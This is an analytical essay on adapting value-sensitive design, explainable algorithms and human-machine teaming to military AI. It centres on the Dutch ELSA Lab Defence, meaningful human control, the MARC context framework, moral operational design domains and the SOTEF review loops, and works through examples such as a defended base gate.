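# Adapting human-machine teaming, explainable algorithms and value-sensitive design to military AI

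## The programme, the three methods and the military setting

Value-sensitive design, explainable algorithms and human-machine teaming are ways of building technology around the people who use it and those it affects. In value-sensitive design, designers identify the people a technology affects, find out what matters to them and turn that into design requirements. An explainable algorithm provides information that helps a person understand, check or contest its output. Human-machine teaming means designing systems so that people and machines can work on a shared task, with roles that can change with the situation. Researchers developed these methods mostly on civilian technology. Armed forces want AI for logistics, planning and decision support as well as for weapons. The ELSA Lab Defence (ELSA stands for ethical, legal and societal aspects), a Dutch research consortium, has set out to adapt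 the three methods to military use.

### The ELSA Lab Defence

The lab is funded through the Dutch Research Agenda (NWA), a programme that the Dutch Research Council (NWO) runs for the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science. At the end of January 2022, an NWO committee approved the lab's project and four others on human-centred AI. The projects in the call received over 10.9 million euros in total, according to the Asser Institute's *Research funding for ELSA Lab Defence project on military artificial intelligence* (2022). Sister labs study health care, the media and household debt.

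TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, leads the consortium. According to the Netherlands AI Coalition's *The Defence ELSA Lab* (2022), TNO and the Netherlands Defence Academy cover the technology; Leiden University and the Asser Institute (a centre for international law in The Hague) cover the law; Delft University of Technology covers the ethics; and The Hague University of Applied Sciences covers the social questions. The Ministry of Defence, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) and the security network Security Delta are also partners.

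The partners give different dates for the project. Leiden University's *ELSA Lab Defence* gives 2022 to 2027 but also describes a four-year project. The Asser Institute's *ELSA Lab Defence* gives a start in June 2023. Security Delta's *ELSA Lab Defence for Responsible AI Usage Officially Launched* puts the official kick-off in September, evidently of 2022, and adds NATO to the parties involved. June 2023 may be when Asser's own share of the work began.

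TU Delft's *ELSA Lab DEFENCE* sets out three tasks for the consortium. Its researchers monitor technological, military and social developments that could change attitudes to military AI. They study how society and defence personnel perceive such AI. They are also developing a methodology, which uses the three methods, for analysing, designing and evaluating military AI in its context of use. The stated reason for this work is that nobody yet knows which systems are acceptable, or under what conditions, so the armed forces may use AI too freely or, out of ignorance or fear, not at all.

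The lab is eventually to become an independent advisory agency that gives tailored advice instead of standard answers. Making it independent will take some work, because the Ministry of Defence is a partner in the lab and an obvious recipient of its advice. TNO also works for the ministry directly, and van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) call the ministry their customer in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, a chapter from TNO. The lab's core question, in the Netherlands AI Coalition's wording, is how the ministry can stay strategically competitive while respecting ethical, legal and social values. This question largely presupposes that the ministry should adopt military AI.

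Most descriptions of the lab name two case studies, (semi-)autonomous robots and AI-based methods against cognitive warfare, which is roughly hostile activity aimed at how people think and decide. TNO researcher Ivana Akrum, writing in 4TU.Ethics' *In pursuit of the ELSA pathway* (2023), lists early-warning systems for countering cognitive warfare, non-lethal autonomous robots and a third case, decision-support systems. She also writes that at the first national congress of the ELSA labs, in December 2022, every lab wanted an "ELSA methodology" but no one seemed to know what it would look like.

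By October 2024, the lab's publications included one on design methodologies for military AI and one on introducing an autonomous military device in line with international humanitarian law, according to the Netherlands AI Coalition's *ELSA Labs magazine* (2024). The magazine also lists workshops at the 2023 REAIM conference on responsible military AI in The Hague and with NATO in London. Akrum and her colleague Marlijn Heijnen were then testing whether team design patterns, reusable schemes for dividing tasks between people and machines, could help with ethical and legal problems. They did not yet have validated patterns. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd et al., 2024) proposes a procedure that links governance, design, development and operation.

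The policy note *Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025) sets out a framework called Military AI Responsibility Contextualisation (MARC). Roy Lindelauf represents the Defence Academy in the lab, but he and Herwin Meerveld wrote the note for a separate international commission. Its ideas are still close to the lab's. The peer-reviewed article *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* (2025) presents MARC as a structured way to assess what responsible use means in a particular operation, on the grounds that general principles leave developers and operators uncertain.

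### The three methods in civilian form

The information scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed value-sensitive design from the 1990s on. Its practitioners move back and forth between three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, they work out whom the technology affects, bystanders as well as users, and what the values at stake mean. In the empirical investigation, they observe and question those people. In the technical investigation, they examine how features of the technology support or hinder the values and design alternatives.

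One of Friedman's early examples was web cookies, the small files that a website stores on a visitor's computer. In their conceptual work, her group concluded that informed consent requires users to receive the relevant information, understand it and be free to refuse. In their technical work, the researchers found that the browsers of the late 1990s met that standard poorly. They then built support for consent into a modified browser, which kept cookies visible at the edge of the window, and tried it out with users.

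Explainable algorithms help people understand why a model produced a result. For example, if a bank's model refuses a loan without explanation, the applicant can only accept the decision or complain. If the output also shows that an unpaid bill weighed heavily, the loan officer can check whether the bill belongs to the applicant, and the applicant can dispute it. An explanation can also give the smallest change that would have reversed the result, such as a slightly lower monthly debt. Both kinds describe the model rather than the applicant, and a clear explanation does not make a bad model better. Van Diggelen and colleagues write that explanations can help prevent a person from trusting the system too much or too little. These errors are usually called over-reliance, accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance, rejecting it when it is right. The lab had a PhD position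 dedicated to this strand, which HCSS advertised for Tilburg University and the Defence Academy.

Teaming is harder to define, because people use the word "team" for many different things. Van Diggelen and colleagues start by contrasting a teammate with a tool, which does exactly what its operator instructs. Cruise control is a tool, because the car holds whatever speed the driver sets. A car that shares the driving comes closer to a teammate if it monitors the road and the driver, signals early that it is nearing the limits of what it can handle, and hands over only when the driver is ready. Members of a team share an understanding of the situation, know each other's roles, keep their goals and plans aligned, and manage the points at which one depends on another, and the machine has to do part of that work. A car that hands a difficult traffic situation to an unprepared driver is not acting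 as a teammate, and the driver will probably be blamed for a design fault. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a moral crumple zone.

Of the three methods, teaming has the weakest claim to a civilian origin. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), a critique of military research funding, traces it to an older cybernetic picture of the human as a component in the middle of complex military systems. It also objects that teaming requires machines with some autonomy, so the ideal of partnership gives armed forces a respectable reason to automate weapons further. The TNO chapter is open to this charge, since it takes the push towards autonomy as given. It gives three practical reasons for that push: radio links fail or the enemy jams them, some operations move too fast for remote control, and a swarm would need too many operators. These reasons explain why an army would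 want autonomy but don't show that it ought to have it. Still, van Diggelen and colleagues accept that some systems may have no morally acceptable use, which they would have little reason to admit if their method merely served to legitimise automation.

### Meaningful human control

Above all, the lab wants all three methods to support meaningful human control, which requires that people, with enough time and information, remain in control of and responsible for what a system does. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two Delft philosophers who joined the lab, gave the concept its best-known philosophical analysis in 2018 and set two conditions for it.

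The first condition, tracking, requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of its environment. The second, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands its capabilities and possible effects, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

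Suppose an army sends a self-driving supply truck to a forward base, and refugees are walking along the road. The commander would want the truck to stop for them. Tracking fails if the truck cannot recognise people on foot, or if its software gives them no weight against the delivery time. Tracing fails if the commander never learned of this defect and the engineers who knew of it did not know that the truck would travel on such a road, because then no one knew enough to answer for the result. Both conditions can be met without a person driving, and a remote operator who sees only a blurred picture may satisfy neither.

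TNO's definition focuses instead on moral decisions. Van Diggelen and colleagues consider control meaningful when humans can make all the moral decisions and machines make none. A moral decision is one that directly or indirectly affects human values such as life, safety, privacy or freedom. People must have enough time, information and understanding of the situation to make it. A machine may carry out a moral decision that people have already made.

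The two accounts can give different results for the same weapon. The TNO chapter gives the example of a naval mine that explodes when it detects the acoustic signature of a certain ship. One could say that people decided when they programmed the signature and that the mine only executes their decision, although the chapter treats such a mine as a borderline case and leaves the boundary to expert judgement. The mine looks worse under the tracking condition, because a ship's engines sound the same after it has surrendered, so the mine cannot respond to the surrender that ought to prevent the explosion.

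There is no internationally agreed definition of meaningful human control. In 2015 more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond such control, but such a ban could be read in several ways. The Asser Institute notes that many people regard fully autonomous weapons as irreconcilable with the law and with human dignity, but that where to draw the red line remains unsettled. A design team that adopts meaningful human control as a requirement therefore has to choose a definition, and that choice will determine whether some cases meet the requirement.

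### What military use does to the methods

Like the military, hospitals deal with grave stakes and banks face people who want to deceive them. Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge that conflicting values, uncertainty and shifting public opinion are common to health care, road traffic and defence. But military use combines several further difficulties, each of which removes something that civilian designers rely on.

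The deepest difference between the civilian and military settings is legal. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants and even allows some attacks in which they expect civilians to die. A military designer therefore cannot assume, as a civilian designer can, that a product which kills someone has failed. The two most relevant principles of this law are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military targets apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at combatants and military targets. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. It therefore concerns what attackers could foresee, and they must weigh civilian harm against military advantage without a common unit for the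 two.

An American colonel described a situation from Afghanistan in which Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and the soldiers below do not know whether families are inside. The soldiers can destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, go in and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, the two principles offer little guidance here. That may be slightly too strong, since a good chance of families inside would count heavily against the air strike. But the principles do not settle how much extra risk the soldiers should accept to spare the people in the building. A designer who lists "safety" as a value likewise has to decide whose safety it refers to.

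The change of law also removes some ready-made guidance. Akrum's first draft of an ELSA method mentions the European AI Act as one framework from which designers can take values. The Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military purposes, so it does not bind the designers of those systems, though they can still borrow from it.

Military AI also has to work against adversaries who study it and adapt. Outside a few fields such as fraud detection, civilian designers can assume that nobody is trying to defeat their system, and that if it worked in testing it will work in similar conditions later. Other drivers, for example, do not study a self-driving car in order to make it crash. The tactics described in the TNO chapter include jamming radio signals, using human shields, hiding weapons in hospitals, and spreading manipulated videos that seem to show troops behaving immorally. Several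 of these exploit an army's own moral standards, which is especially awkward for value-sensitive design. Once opponents learn that a robot halts whenever it sees a civilian, they can protect themselves by keeping a civilian nearby. Explanations can also give adversaries useful information. If a detector reveals which features made a message look hostile, they can leave those features out of the next one.

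Military secrecy undermines an assumption behind the ELSA labs' criteria, that outsiders can examine a design and argue with it. Under the criteria TU Delft lists, labs must involve business, government, research institutes and the public as active participants, share what they learn with the national AI ecosystem, and communicate their findings transparently. A lab that studies food or household debt can do this without much trouble. For a covert intelligence mission, only people with clearance may see the scenario, the data and the test results, and they are seldom the people most likely to object.

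Rank can make participants less willing to speak openly. This matters because people who run civilian workshops assume that participants will say what they think, and the language of teams suggests colleagues who may question one another. A corporal in a workshop with her captain may keep her doubts about a robot to herself, and in the field she cannot simply decline to work with it, as a customer can close an app. Rank can also help to establish who is responsible. Soldiers in TNO's study linked responsibility and accountability to the chain of command, and a structure in which everyone knows who gives orders to whom ought to make responsibility easier to trace than in many companies.

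Yet that chain is long. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the path from the political decision to go to war to the execution of an attack into 24 stages. Civilian designers tend to build explanations and controls for a single user making an identifiable decision, like the loan officer or the driver above, but in the military case there may be no such person. A system that only sorts radar contacts into friendly and hostile may still lead someone several stages later to open fire. The analyst who could have questioned the classification is then a different person from the commander who relies on it, and the commander may never have seen the system's explanation. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no single one seems responsible for it. *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* (2023) takes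 a more favourable view of the technology but similarly argues that debate about responsible AI should cover every step of military decision-making, rather than focus mainly on the engagement of targets.

Value-sensitive design also assumes that designers can reach the people a system affects, or at least someone who can speak for them. Friedman's group could talk to people who used browsers. Designers of a military robot cannot hold a workshop with the family whose house it may search two years from now, in a country where the army is not yet present, or with enemy combatants, whose lives the law also protects once they surrender. *Contestable Military AI* observes that most work on the ethics of military AI takes the deployer's perspective. The TNO chapter partly confirms this. Its method calls for representatives of civilians in the analysis of moral risks, but the participants in its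 own trial were eight soldiers. The lab's research on public attitudes does not obviously fill the gap, since the views of people in the Netherlands are a poor substitute for the views of people who live where the Dutch army operates.

Finally, civilian developers often learn from failures after release. They rely on having many ordinary cases, correctable errors and stable conditions. The military events that matter most are rare, and some of the errors are irreversible. Even if a system gets through 300 independent trials without a grave error, its true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and that limit holds only for conditions like those of the trials. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore want failures to happen in the laboratory, through repeated tests of different team designs, before a system is used outside it.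 How far this helps depends on how well the simulated missions resemble real ones, and the soldiers in their study pointed out that missions seldom go according to plan.

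## Fixing where the system may be used and who reviews it

A design team must specify which system it is working on and where soldiers will use it before it looks for values or divides up decisions. Much of the debate about military AI skips this step. According to *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), people often use "AI" so loosely that readers cannot tell whether they mean one type of system or many. A program that predicts when a truck will need new brakes raises few of the questions that a gun with automatic target recognition does.

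*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a chapter on moral responsibility for civilian harm, bases its description of a system on an Australian checklist, the Responsible AI in Defence Toolkit. The team completing the checklist explains what the AI component is, how it will work, how operators interact with it, the military setting where they will use it, and how it fits into the wider system commanders use to control operations. The setting and the component's place in the command system can both change while the software stays the same.

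Official policy makes the human involvement a system needs depend on its setting, but does not describe that setting. *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* quotes the American directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a British principle that refers to the appropriate form of human involvement. A design team has to work out what is appropriate for its own system.

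### The dimensions of context

Meerveld and Lindelauf want their contextualisation framework, MARC, to help with this. It has three dimensions. The domain is land, sea, air, space or cyberspace. There are five types of operation. Offensive and defensive operations can each be kinetic (using physical force) or non-kinetic, which makes four, and the fifth is service and support. The phase of conflict is peace, the grey zone of hostile acts short of war, or high-intensity warfare. Together, the dimensions give 75 contexts (5 × 5 × 3).

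The domain and the task both affect what transparency requires. An underwater vehicle works from faint and noisy signals, so it can only estimate how likely it is that an object is a mine. Its operator may have to act at once, and so needs to see quickly how confident the system is. Satellites follow predictable orbits, and decisions about avoiding a collision usually unfold over hours or days, so reviewers have time to audit the calculation before and after a manoeuvre. Within each domain, the time available depends on the task. A satellite operator facing an anti-satellite missile would have little time, while an analyst studying last month's sonar recordings would not be rushed.

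The type of operation affects when people can exercise control. In a defensive, non-kinetic operation, an armed force might use an autonomous cyber agent, a program that watches a network and disconnects compromised computers. People cannot approve each of its actions, so Meerveld and Lindelauf shift accountability to strategic oversight, which means making sure in advance that the agent will act predictably and that people can trace what it did. They write that ethical and legal standards demand full human control of weapons in high-intensity combat. That goes further than the law, which contains no agreed rule of this kind. For decades, navies have used guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles.

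The phase of conflict can change the meaning of a principle. When the cyber agent defends an electricity grid in the grey zone, for example, it has to stop intruders without cutting off civilian services, and the military has to work openly with civilian agencies. Meerveld and Lindelauf use "proportionality" here for a response that neither escalates tensions nor violates another state's sovereignty, which differs from its meaning in an armed attack. A proportionality check designed for one phase would therefore be wrong for the other.

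MARC, as presented in *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain*, structures an assessment but does not specify what is responsible in any of the 75 contexts. For that, Meerveld and Lindelauf recommend guidance ethics, a workshop method in which participants discuss the effects of a technology in a particular setting and agree on possible courses of action. An online repository would store the results by context. They name operators, planners, technologists, ethicists, lawyers and policymakers as participants, but not the civilians who live where the mission takes place. Meerveld and Lindelauf also concede that real missions span domains and that the line between offence and defence can blur, in which case a team has to combine several contexts.

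Even the right context may be too broad. Van Diggelen and colleagues list further factors that can alter the moral assessment, including the presence of civilians, the adversary's tactics and whether the targets are human. None of these is a dimension of MARC. A naval gun defending a ship falls into the same context (sea, defensive kinetic, high-intensity warfare) whether the ship is in mid-ocean or in a busy harbour, where firing the gun could kill people on the quay.

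### The moral operational design domain

Engineers of self-driving cars use the term operational design domain for the conditions in which they have designed a car to drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. The moral operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system, as designed, behaves in a morally acceptable way. The two domains can differ. For example, a gun may hit what it aims at in a harbour even though firing there would be morally unacceptable. Meaningful human control requires designers to make the moral domain explicit, and the system and its users to stay within it.

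Goalkeeper, a Dutch-built gun that defends ships at close range, has its own radar and, in automatic mode, can detect, track and fire at a target without a further command. Crews may use that mode only at sea and against fast incoming missiles. There are moral reasons for both conditions. At sea, stray rounds are unlikely to hit bystanders. A missile has nobody on board and cannot surrender. At twice the speed of sound, it also covers ten kilometres in about 15 seconds, so a crew that had to approve every shot might lose the ship.

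Such conditions need careful wording. Some anti-ship missiles are subsonic and fly barely faster than an airliner, so speed alone cannot distinguish the two. Height and course matter too. Limiting the system to use at sea does not remove the risk to airliners either. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655, which was climbing over the Persian Gulf, for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines this case together with incidents in which Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft. Because people made the decision to fire on the *Vincennes*, the domain should cover the conditions in which the crew can use the machine well, such as how much time they have and what they can see, as well as what the machine can handle.

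The domain where a system may be used can specify how much human control each situation requires, rather than only permit or forbid use. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules for weapons. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its task, and the "then" part states how the law should require humans and the machine to share control. For a ship's gun, one rule could allow automatic fire at missiles on the open sea under a crew member's supervision, and another could require a human command for every shot near the coast. Such rules also describe weapons more accurately. *Bounded Autonomy* (Schraagen, 2024) argues that weapon systems are never simply autonomous but have bounded autonomy, much as people have bounded rationality.

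Let M be the set of conditions in which an armed force might use a system and the system behaves acceptably. Soldiers may use the system only in M. If M is empty, they may not use it anywhere, which amounts to a ban on that system. Designers can reach this result by examining each condition in turn, without first taking a position on autonomous weapons in general. The ban applies only to the system as designed. A better sensor, or a design in which people make more of the decisions, might add conditions to M, whereas a treaty prohibiting the whole class of weapon would still apply.

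A domain can also be empty in practice, when acceptable conditions exist but no one can tell when they hold. For example, a robot might be permitted to fire into a building only when no civilian is inside, but neither its sensors nor its operator can find out whether one is. The team's first version of M is bound to be provisional, because the team has not yet asked the people affected what they value.

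### The four loops

Opponents change their tactics, engineers update software, and views of what is acceptable change, so someone has to keep reviewing the domain. The socio-technical feedback loop, or SOTEF, is a procedure for these reviews. Heijnen and colleagues divide it into four loops that run on different timescales throughout a system's life. People in the slower loops set the terms for those in the faster loops, and people in the faster loops report back what they learn.

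| Loop | What people decide | Who mainly acts | What they report back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Which laws, policies and principles apply, and which uses they exclude | Legislators, policymakers, legal experts | (The slowest loop: it receives reports from the others) |
| Design | What the system is for, who does which task, and what the requirements are | Military authorities, planners, experts on human-AI interaction, future users | New applications that existing rules do not cover well |
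| Development | How to build the system, train its users and check both against the requirements | AI engineers, developers of training | Requirements that conflict or that engineers cannot meet |
| Operation | Whether to deploy the system, how to configure it, and when to intervene | Commanders, operators, trainers | Incidents, reviews after missions and decisions not to deploy |

Heijnen and colleagues think governance already has proven methods, such as committees and debates, but that people often use them only once, or revisit a particular application only when events force them to. In the design loop, they want governance representatives to tell developers which requirements they must follow strictly and where they have some freedom. Development covers the organisation around the machine as well as the software. Operation includes reviews before and after a mission, since people cannot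 always intervene directly.

Heijnen and colleagues also sort methods of control by response time, the interval between a person's act of control and the behaviour that the person wants to control. A long response time is more than a day. For example, legislators could prohibit the use of a system in cities. A medium one is between ten seconds and a day, which could be enough for a soldier and a machine to draw up a mission plan together. An immediate one is less than ten seconds, as when a remote operator takes over a surveillance robot because something unexpected has happened. They add that these limits depend on the context and the level of risk. A faster method is not necessarily better, because an operator who takes over with three seconds left has the latest information but hardly any time to think, while legislators have plenty of time but know nothing about the particular case.

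### A gun at the base gate

Heijnen and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a fictional military base in a city. For months, attackers have disguised car bombs as civilian traffic and accelerated as they neared the gate. The commander has authorised remotely activated rapid-fire guns that can stop a light vehicle. Once a guard gives the order, the guns can fire automatically within a set zone. The main risk is to bystanders, partly because space is too limited for the base's own personnel to always stay out of the zone. The guard may also mistake an ordinary car for a hostile one, or the reverse.

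In the governance loop, lawyers review the weapon before anyone uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. Because of the words "some or all", reviewers could accept the guns behind a marked barrier but rule them out beside a market. The review thus resembles drawing a moral operational design domain, though it covers only what the law prohibits. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the outcome. It is less clear whether the duty extends to software that only recommends targets. *Combat Code Compliance* (Afina, 2024) examines what humanitarian law implies for the stages of developing targeting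 AI, not just for its use.

A legal review of the guns does not settle whether the base needs them. *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, puts the decision whether to use a system at all at the start of its life cycle. It argues that if people consider human control and responsibility only once development has begun, they will already have made many of the choices implicitly. The base-gate example is open to this criticism. Heijnen and colleagues consider AI because the guards must decide quickly, but concrete blocks that force cars to slow down might give the guards the same few extra seconds. Their own list of control methods includes putting a fence around a machine's workplace.

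If the commander still wants the guns, the design loop has to account for how little time the guard has. If the zone starts 100 metres from the gate, a car entering it at 60 kilometres an hour will reach the gate in six seconds. The guard's last decision therefore falls in the immediate class, and most of the control has to come earlier, through the limits of the zone, the alert level at which the guards may arm the guns, and the barriers and signs on the road. The legal review also leads to requirements for the guard's interface and for what the guns do automatically if something fails.

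The designers would also have to settle whether the guard or the software chooses the target, because the example's description of the guns fits either reading. If the guard identifies a particular car and orders the guns to fire at it, they carry out a human decision, but if the order covers any car that later meets certain criteria, the software has to judge which cars meet them. A rule that the guns may fire only into an empty zone would protect any of the base's own people who happen to be there, but it could also leave the gate undefended during an attack. Someone with the authority to accept that risk, or to refuse it and give up the guns, has to decide.

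In the development loop, engineers can easily settle moral questions without noticing. Heijnen and colleagues list the selection of training data as one control method, in which engineers compile images of representative "hostile vehicles". But these attackers disguise their cars as civilian traffic. An engineer who includes many old vans, because the last few attackers drove old vans, makes the guns more likely to target an innocent van driver. Similarly, lowering the score at which the software labels a car hostile will stop more bombs but also kill more innocent people.

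Heijnen and colleagues warn against this because developers would then determine how the system behaves without proper support for their choices. They propose specifying in the design where developers have latitude and how they should report conflicts. That will help with questions that people recognise as moral. But the choice of pictures looks like a technical matter, and their table assigns it to AI engineers alone.

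In the operation loop, someone has to configure the guns for this particular gate before they go into use, by drawing the zone, setting the alert level and telling the guards about, for example, the school around the corner. According to Heijnen and colleagues, discussions of responsible AI often neglect the interval between development and use, and methods to support configuration do not yet exist. The developers could expect the unit to adjust the zone while the unit assumes the delivered settings are already approved, leaving the guard with a zone that an engineer drew for a different street. Software that runs all the time on permanent sensors has no obvious moment for checking the settings, so the designers have to create one.

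Experience at the gate can then change decisions in the other loops. Suppose the guards record that the software marked a delivery van as hostile four times in a month because its driver had accelerated to clear a junction. Trainers can teach the guards to expect this error, developers can retrain the software, and designers can move the zone away from the junction. If the errors continue, lawyers can restrict the approved use, and policymakers can tighten a principle that turned out to be too vague. If the ministry treats ethics as a single approval before delivery, the ethics committee won't learn of the errors and none of these changes will happen.

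### Who reviews the system

Under SOTEF, the responsibilities of lawyers, engineers and commanders depend on the methods that people choose in each loop. Those with an overview of the whole system should direct the regular reviews, but in a large ministry with outside suppliers, it is quite possible that nobody has one. Heijnen and colleagues also acknowledge that stakeholders may lack time and money, may fear being co-opted, and seldom cooperate as openly as the procedure requires.

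Britain has at least named some reviewers. After the UK Ministry of Defence issued its AI directive, *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), each of its component organisations nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These senior leaders must ensure that their organisation adopts and governs AI responsibly, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The ministry also has an ethics panel with members from defence, academia, industry and civil society. By the time of that report, the panel had met ten times and reviewed draft policy and real case studies. These arrangements are better than a single approval, and they give people somewhere to take a complaint. But the same officer is responsible for both adopting and restraining AI, and a senior leader is unlikely to check the zone at a particular gate.

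Reviewers also need to know what to look for once a system is in use. The American defence toolkit, in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, has teams check that the task specification and data inputs remain valid, and set up procedures to detect drift in the system's performance, changes in the operational context, errors, misuse, and loss of skills among the people who work with it. Skill loss is easy to miss because the machine may be performing as well as ever. A guard who has not identified a vehicle unaided for a year may no longer be able to overrule the software.

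*Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* argues for repeated review even where nobody can predict the failures. The first accidents may be unavoidable, but armed forces can prevent many failures from recurring if they report and analyse them and adapt accordingly. Meerveld and Lindelauf propose supporting this with an incident database that separates minor sensor errors from grave events such as the misfire of a lethal weapon. The argument is persuasive about recurrence, but less so for the people killed in the first accident, who had no say in whether the army should learn this way. The approach depends on units reporting their failures frankly and on enough people having clearance to read the reports.

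### Human agency across the life cycle

Heijnen and colleagues proposed SOTEF in 2024 but did not test it. The base gate example only illustrates the procedure. They assumed that combining methods would make a system behave better, and were still developing realistic use cases on which to try the methods when they wrote. No published trial of the whole procedure seems to have followed. A useful trial would have two teams design the same system, with only one team using the loops, and count how many planted problems each team found.

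Later work has mostly developed the idea that control has to run through a system's whole life. Much of it concerns human agency, which Opinio Juris' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Military Domain and the Responsible AI Framework* (2024) defines as the ability to make choices and act. Working with machines may change the quality of that agency in warfare even when a person remains formally in charge. Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, treat this as a concern across the life cycle. For example, the guard at the gate gives the order to fire, but other people decided months earlier what she would see on her screen, which cars the software would mark and how many seconds she would have.

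A framework that considers only the operator is inadequate. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* criticises an earlier framework for autonomous weapons on this ground, because the operator was practically the only human agent in it. The Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* similarly treats choosing and attacking targets as one part of a larger system that includes the AI's life cycle.

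The practical advice in this literature has much in common with SOTEF. Before development, people should decide whether they need the system at all. During design, they should specify the purpose of human involvement, which varies. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, which draws on four years of work by a NATO research group, mentions performance, resilience, safety, legality and ethical commitments as possible reasons. A person who is there to catch technical faults needs different information from one who is there to make a legal judgement. Assaad and Hepworth (2025) recommend managing the whole process with a standard life-cycle model from systems engineering. This has the advantage that engineers already know how to use such a model. However, Assaad and Hepworth concentrate on technical and procedural accountability, and a complete set of signed documents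 can show who approved the zone at the gate without showing that the approval was right.

Some researchers have begun this work inside a running project. In *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) describe an ethics framework that is being developed alongside a drone meant to help triage battlefield casualties. Unlike outside critics of a finished product, they can still influence the design. But their article is a position paper on unfinished work, so it cannot yet show whether the framework leads to a better drone.

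All these reviews take time, and armed forces are trying to buy AI faster. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) describes efforts to speed up procurement in Ukraine, the United States and Britain, and the legal obligations and policy commitments that states must still meet. The pressure is greatest for software that engineers update during a war. If a new version arrives every few weeks and a full legal review takes months, units will either fight with outdated software or use versions that nobody has reviewed. Reviewers could avoid this by agreeing in advance which changes need a new review. They would require one for a new set of vehicle images, for example, but not for a clearer font on the guard's screen.

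## Finding the values at stake and turning them into requirements

Heijnen and colleagues see two main challenges in the design loop: selecting the right stakeholders, meaning the people who use a system or feel its effects, and translating what those people value into concrete requirements. The guard at the base gate, the delivery driver and the children at the nearby school all have a stake in how the guns behave, but a design team will probably invite only the guard to its meetings. The requirements would then miss any concerns that only the driver or the children would have raised.

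### Choosing whom to ask

Value-sensitive design covers bystanders as well as users, but Friedman and her colleagues do not prescribe how to find them. *Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit et al., 2023) borrows a procedure from the systems theorist Werner Ulrich for an Australian project on autonomous military systems. Ulrich separates the people involved in producing a system from the people it affects, and gives priority to the affected. Their concerns then help determine whom the designers invite next. If the affected people worry about their health, for example, the designers bring in a medical expert.

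The choice of stakeholders changes the system. A team that puts the protection of its own soldiers first may accept a system that marks many innocent people, messages or objects as hostile (false positives), whereas a team that starts from the law would rather the system miss some hostile people.

The Australian researchers counted soldiers and the citizens of hostile nations among their stakeholders, but recruited neither. Including serving members of the Australian Defence Force or people outside Australia would have complicated the university's ethics approval and delayed the work beyond its funding. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, which is serious because the project dealt with a drone that drops bombs, and the missing groups are the people who might operate it or be bombed by it. There were also smaller gaps in participation. Only seven of the 18 people invited to interviews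 took part. The interviews suggested that designers should actively include people over 60, whose habits may differ from those in a system's training data, yet only one of the 17 participants in the next session came from the oldest age bracket.

Designers should consider enemy fighters separately, because these fighters have two kinds of interest in the system. They want it to fail, which designers have no duty to accommodate. They also have legally protected interests, such as being able to surrender or lie wounded without the system treating them as targets. A red team (an army's own personnel playing the enemy) can show designers how opponents would exploit a robot that halts for civilians. But its job is to win, so it is poorly suited to represent the wounded. A lawyer or someone from the Red Cross can do that better, so a design team should give the two jobs to different people.

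### What each way of asking misses

When designers cannot reach the people in a mission area, they can ask proxies, such as aid workers who know the region or refugees who come from it. A proxy may know that men there carry rifles at weddings, which an engineer is unlikely to guess from a picture of an armed crowd. However, the designers choose the proxies, and may well choose people they find easy to work with. A refugee who left a city ten years ago may remember its customs without knowing what the people living there now fear, and he cannot accept a risk on their behalf. It would help to record which group each proxy stands in for and which questions the proxy could not answer.

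Anonymous input reduces the influence of rank on a discussion. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues used a group decision room, a focus group in which everyone types at the same time under a nickname. In two hours, the 17 participants listed 51 values, which the researchers sorted into seven categories, including reliability, accountability and security. The participants also identified a clear tension between response time and keeping a human in the loop, which they attributed mainly to distrust of autonomous systems.

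Anonymity makes it easier for a corporal to disagree with her captain in such a session, but it is hard to preserve in a small unit. If only two people saw a robot fail, their colleagues will know who described the failure. The researchers had also given participants a list of example values from published principles, so traceability and accountability appear in the results partly because they were on that list.

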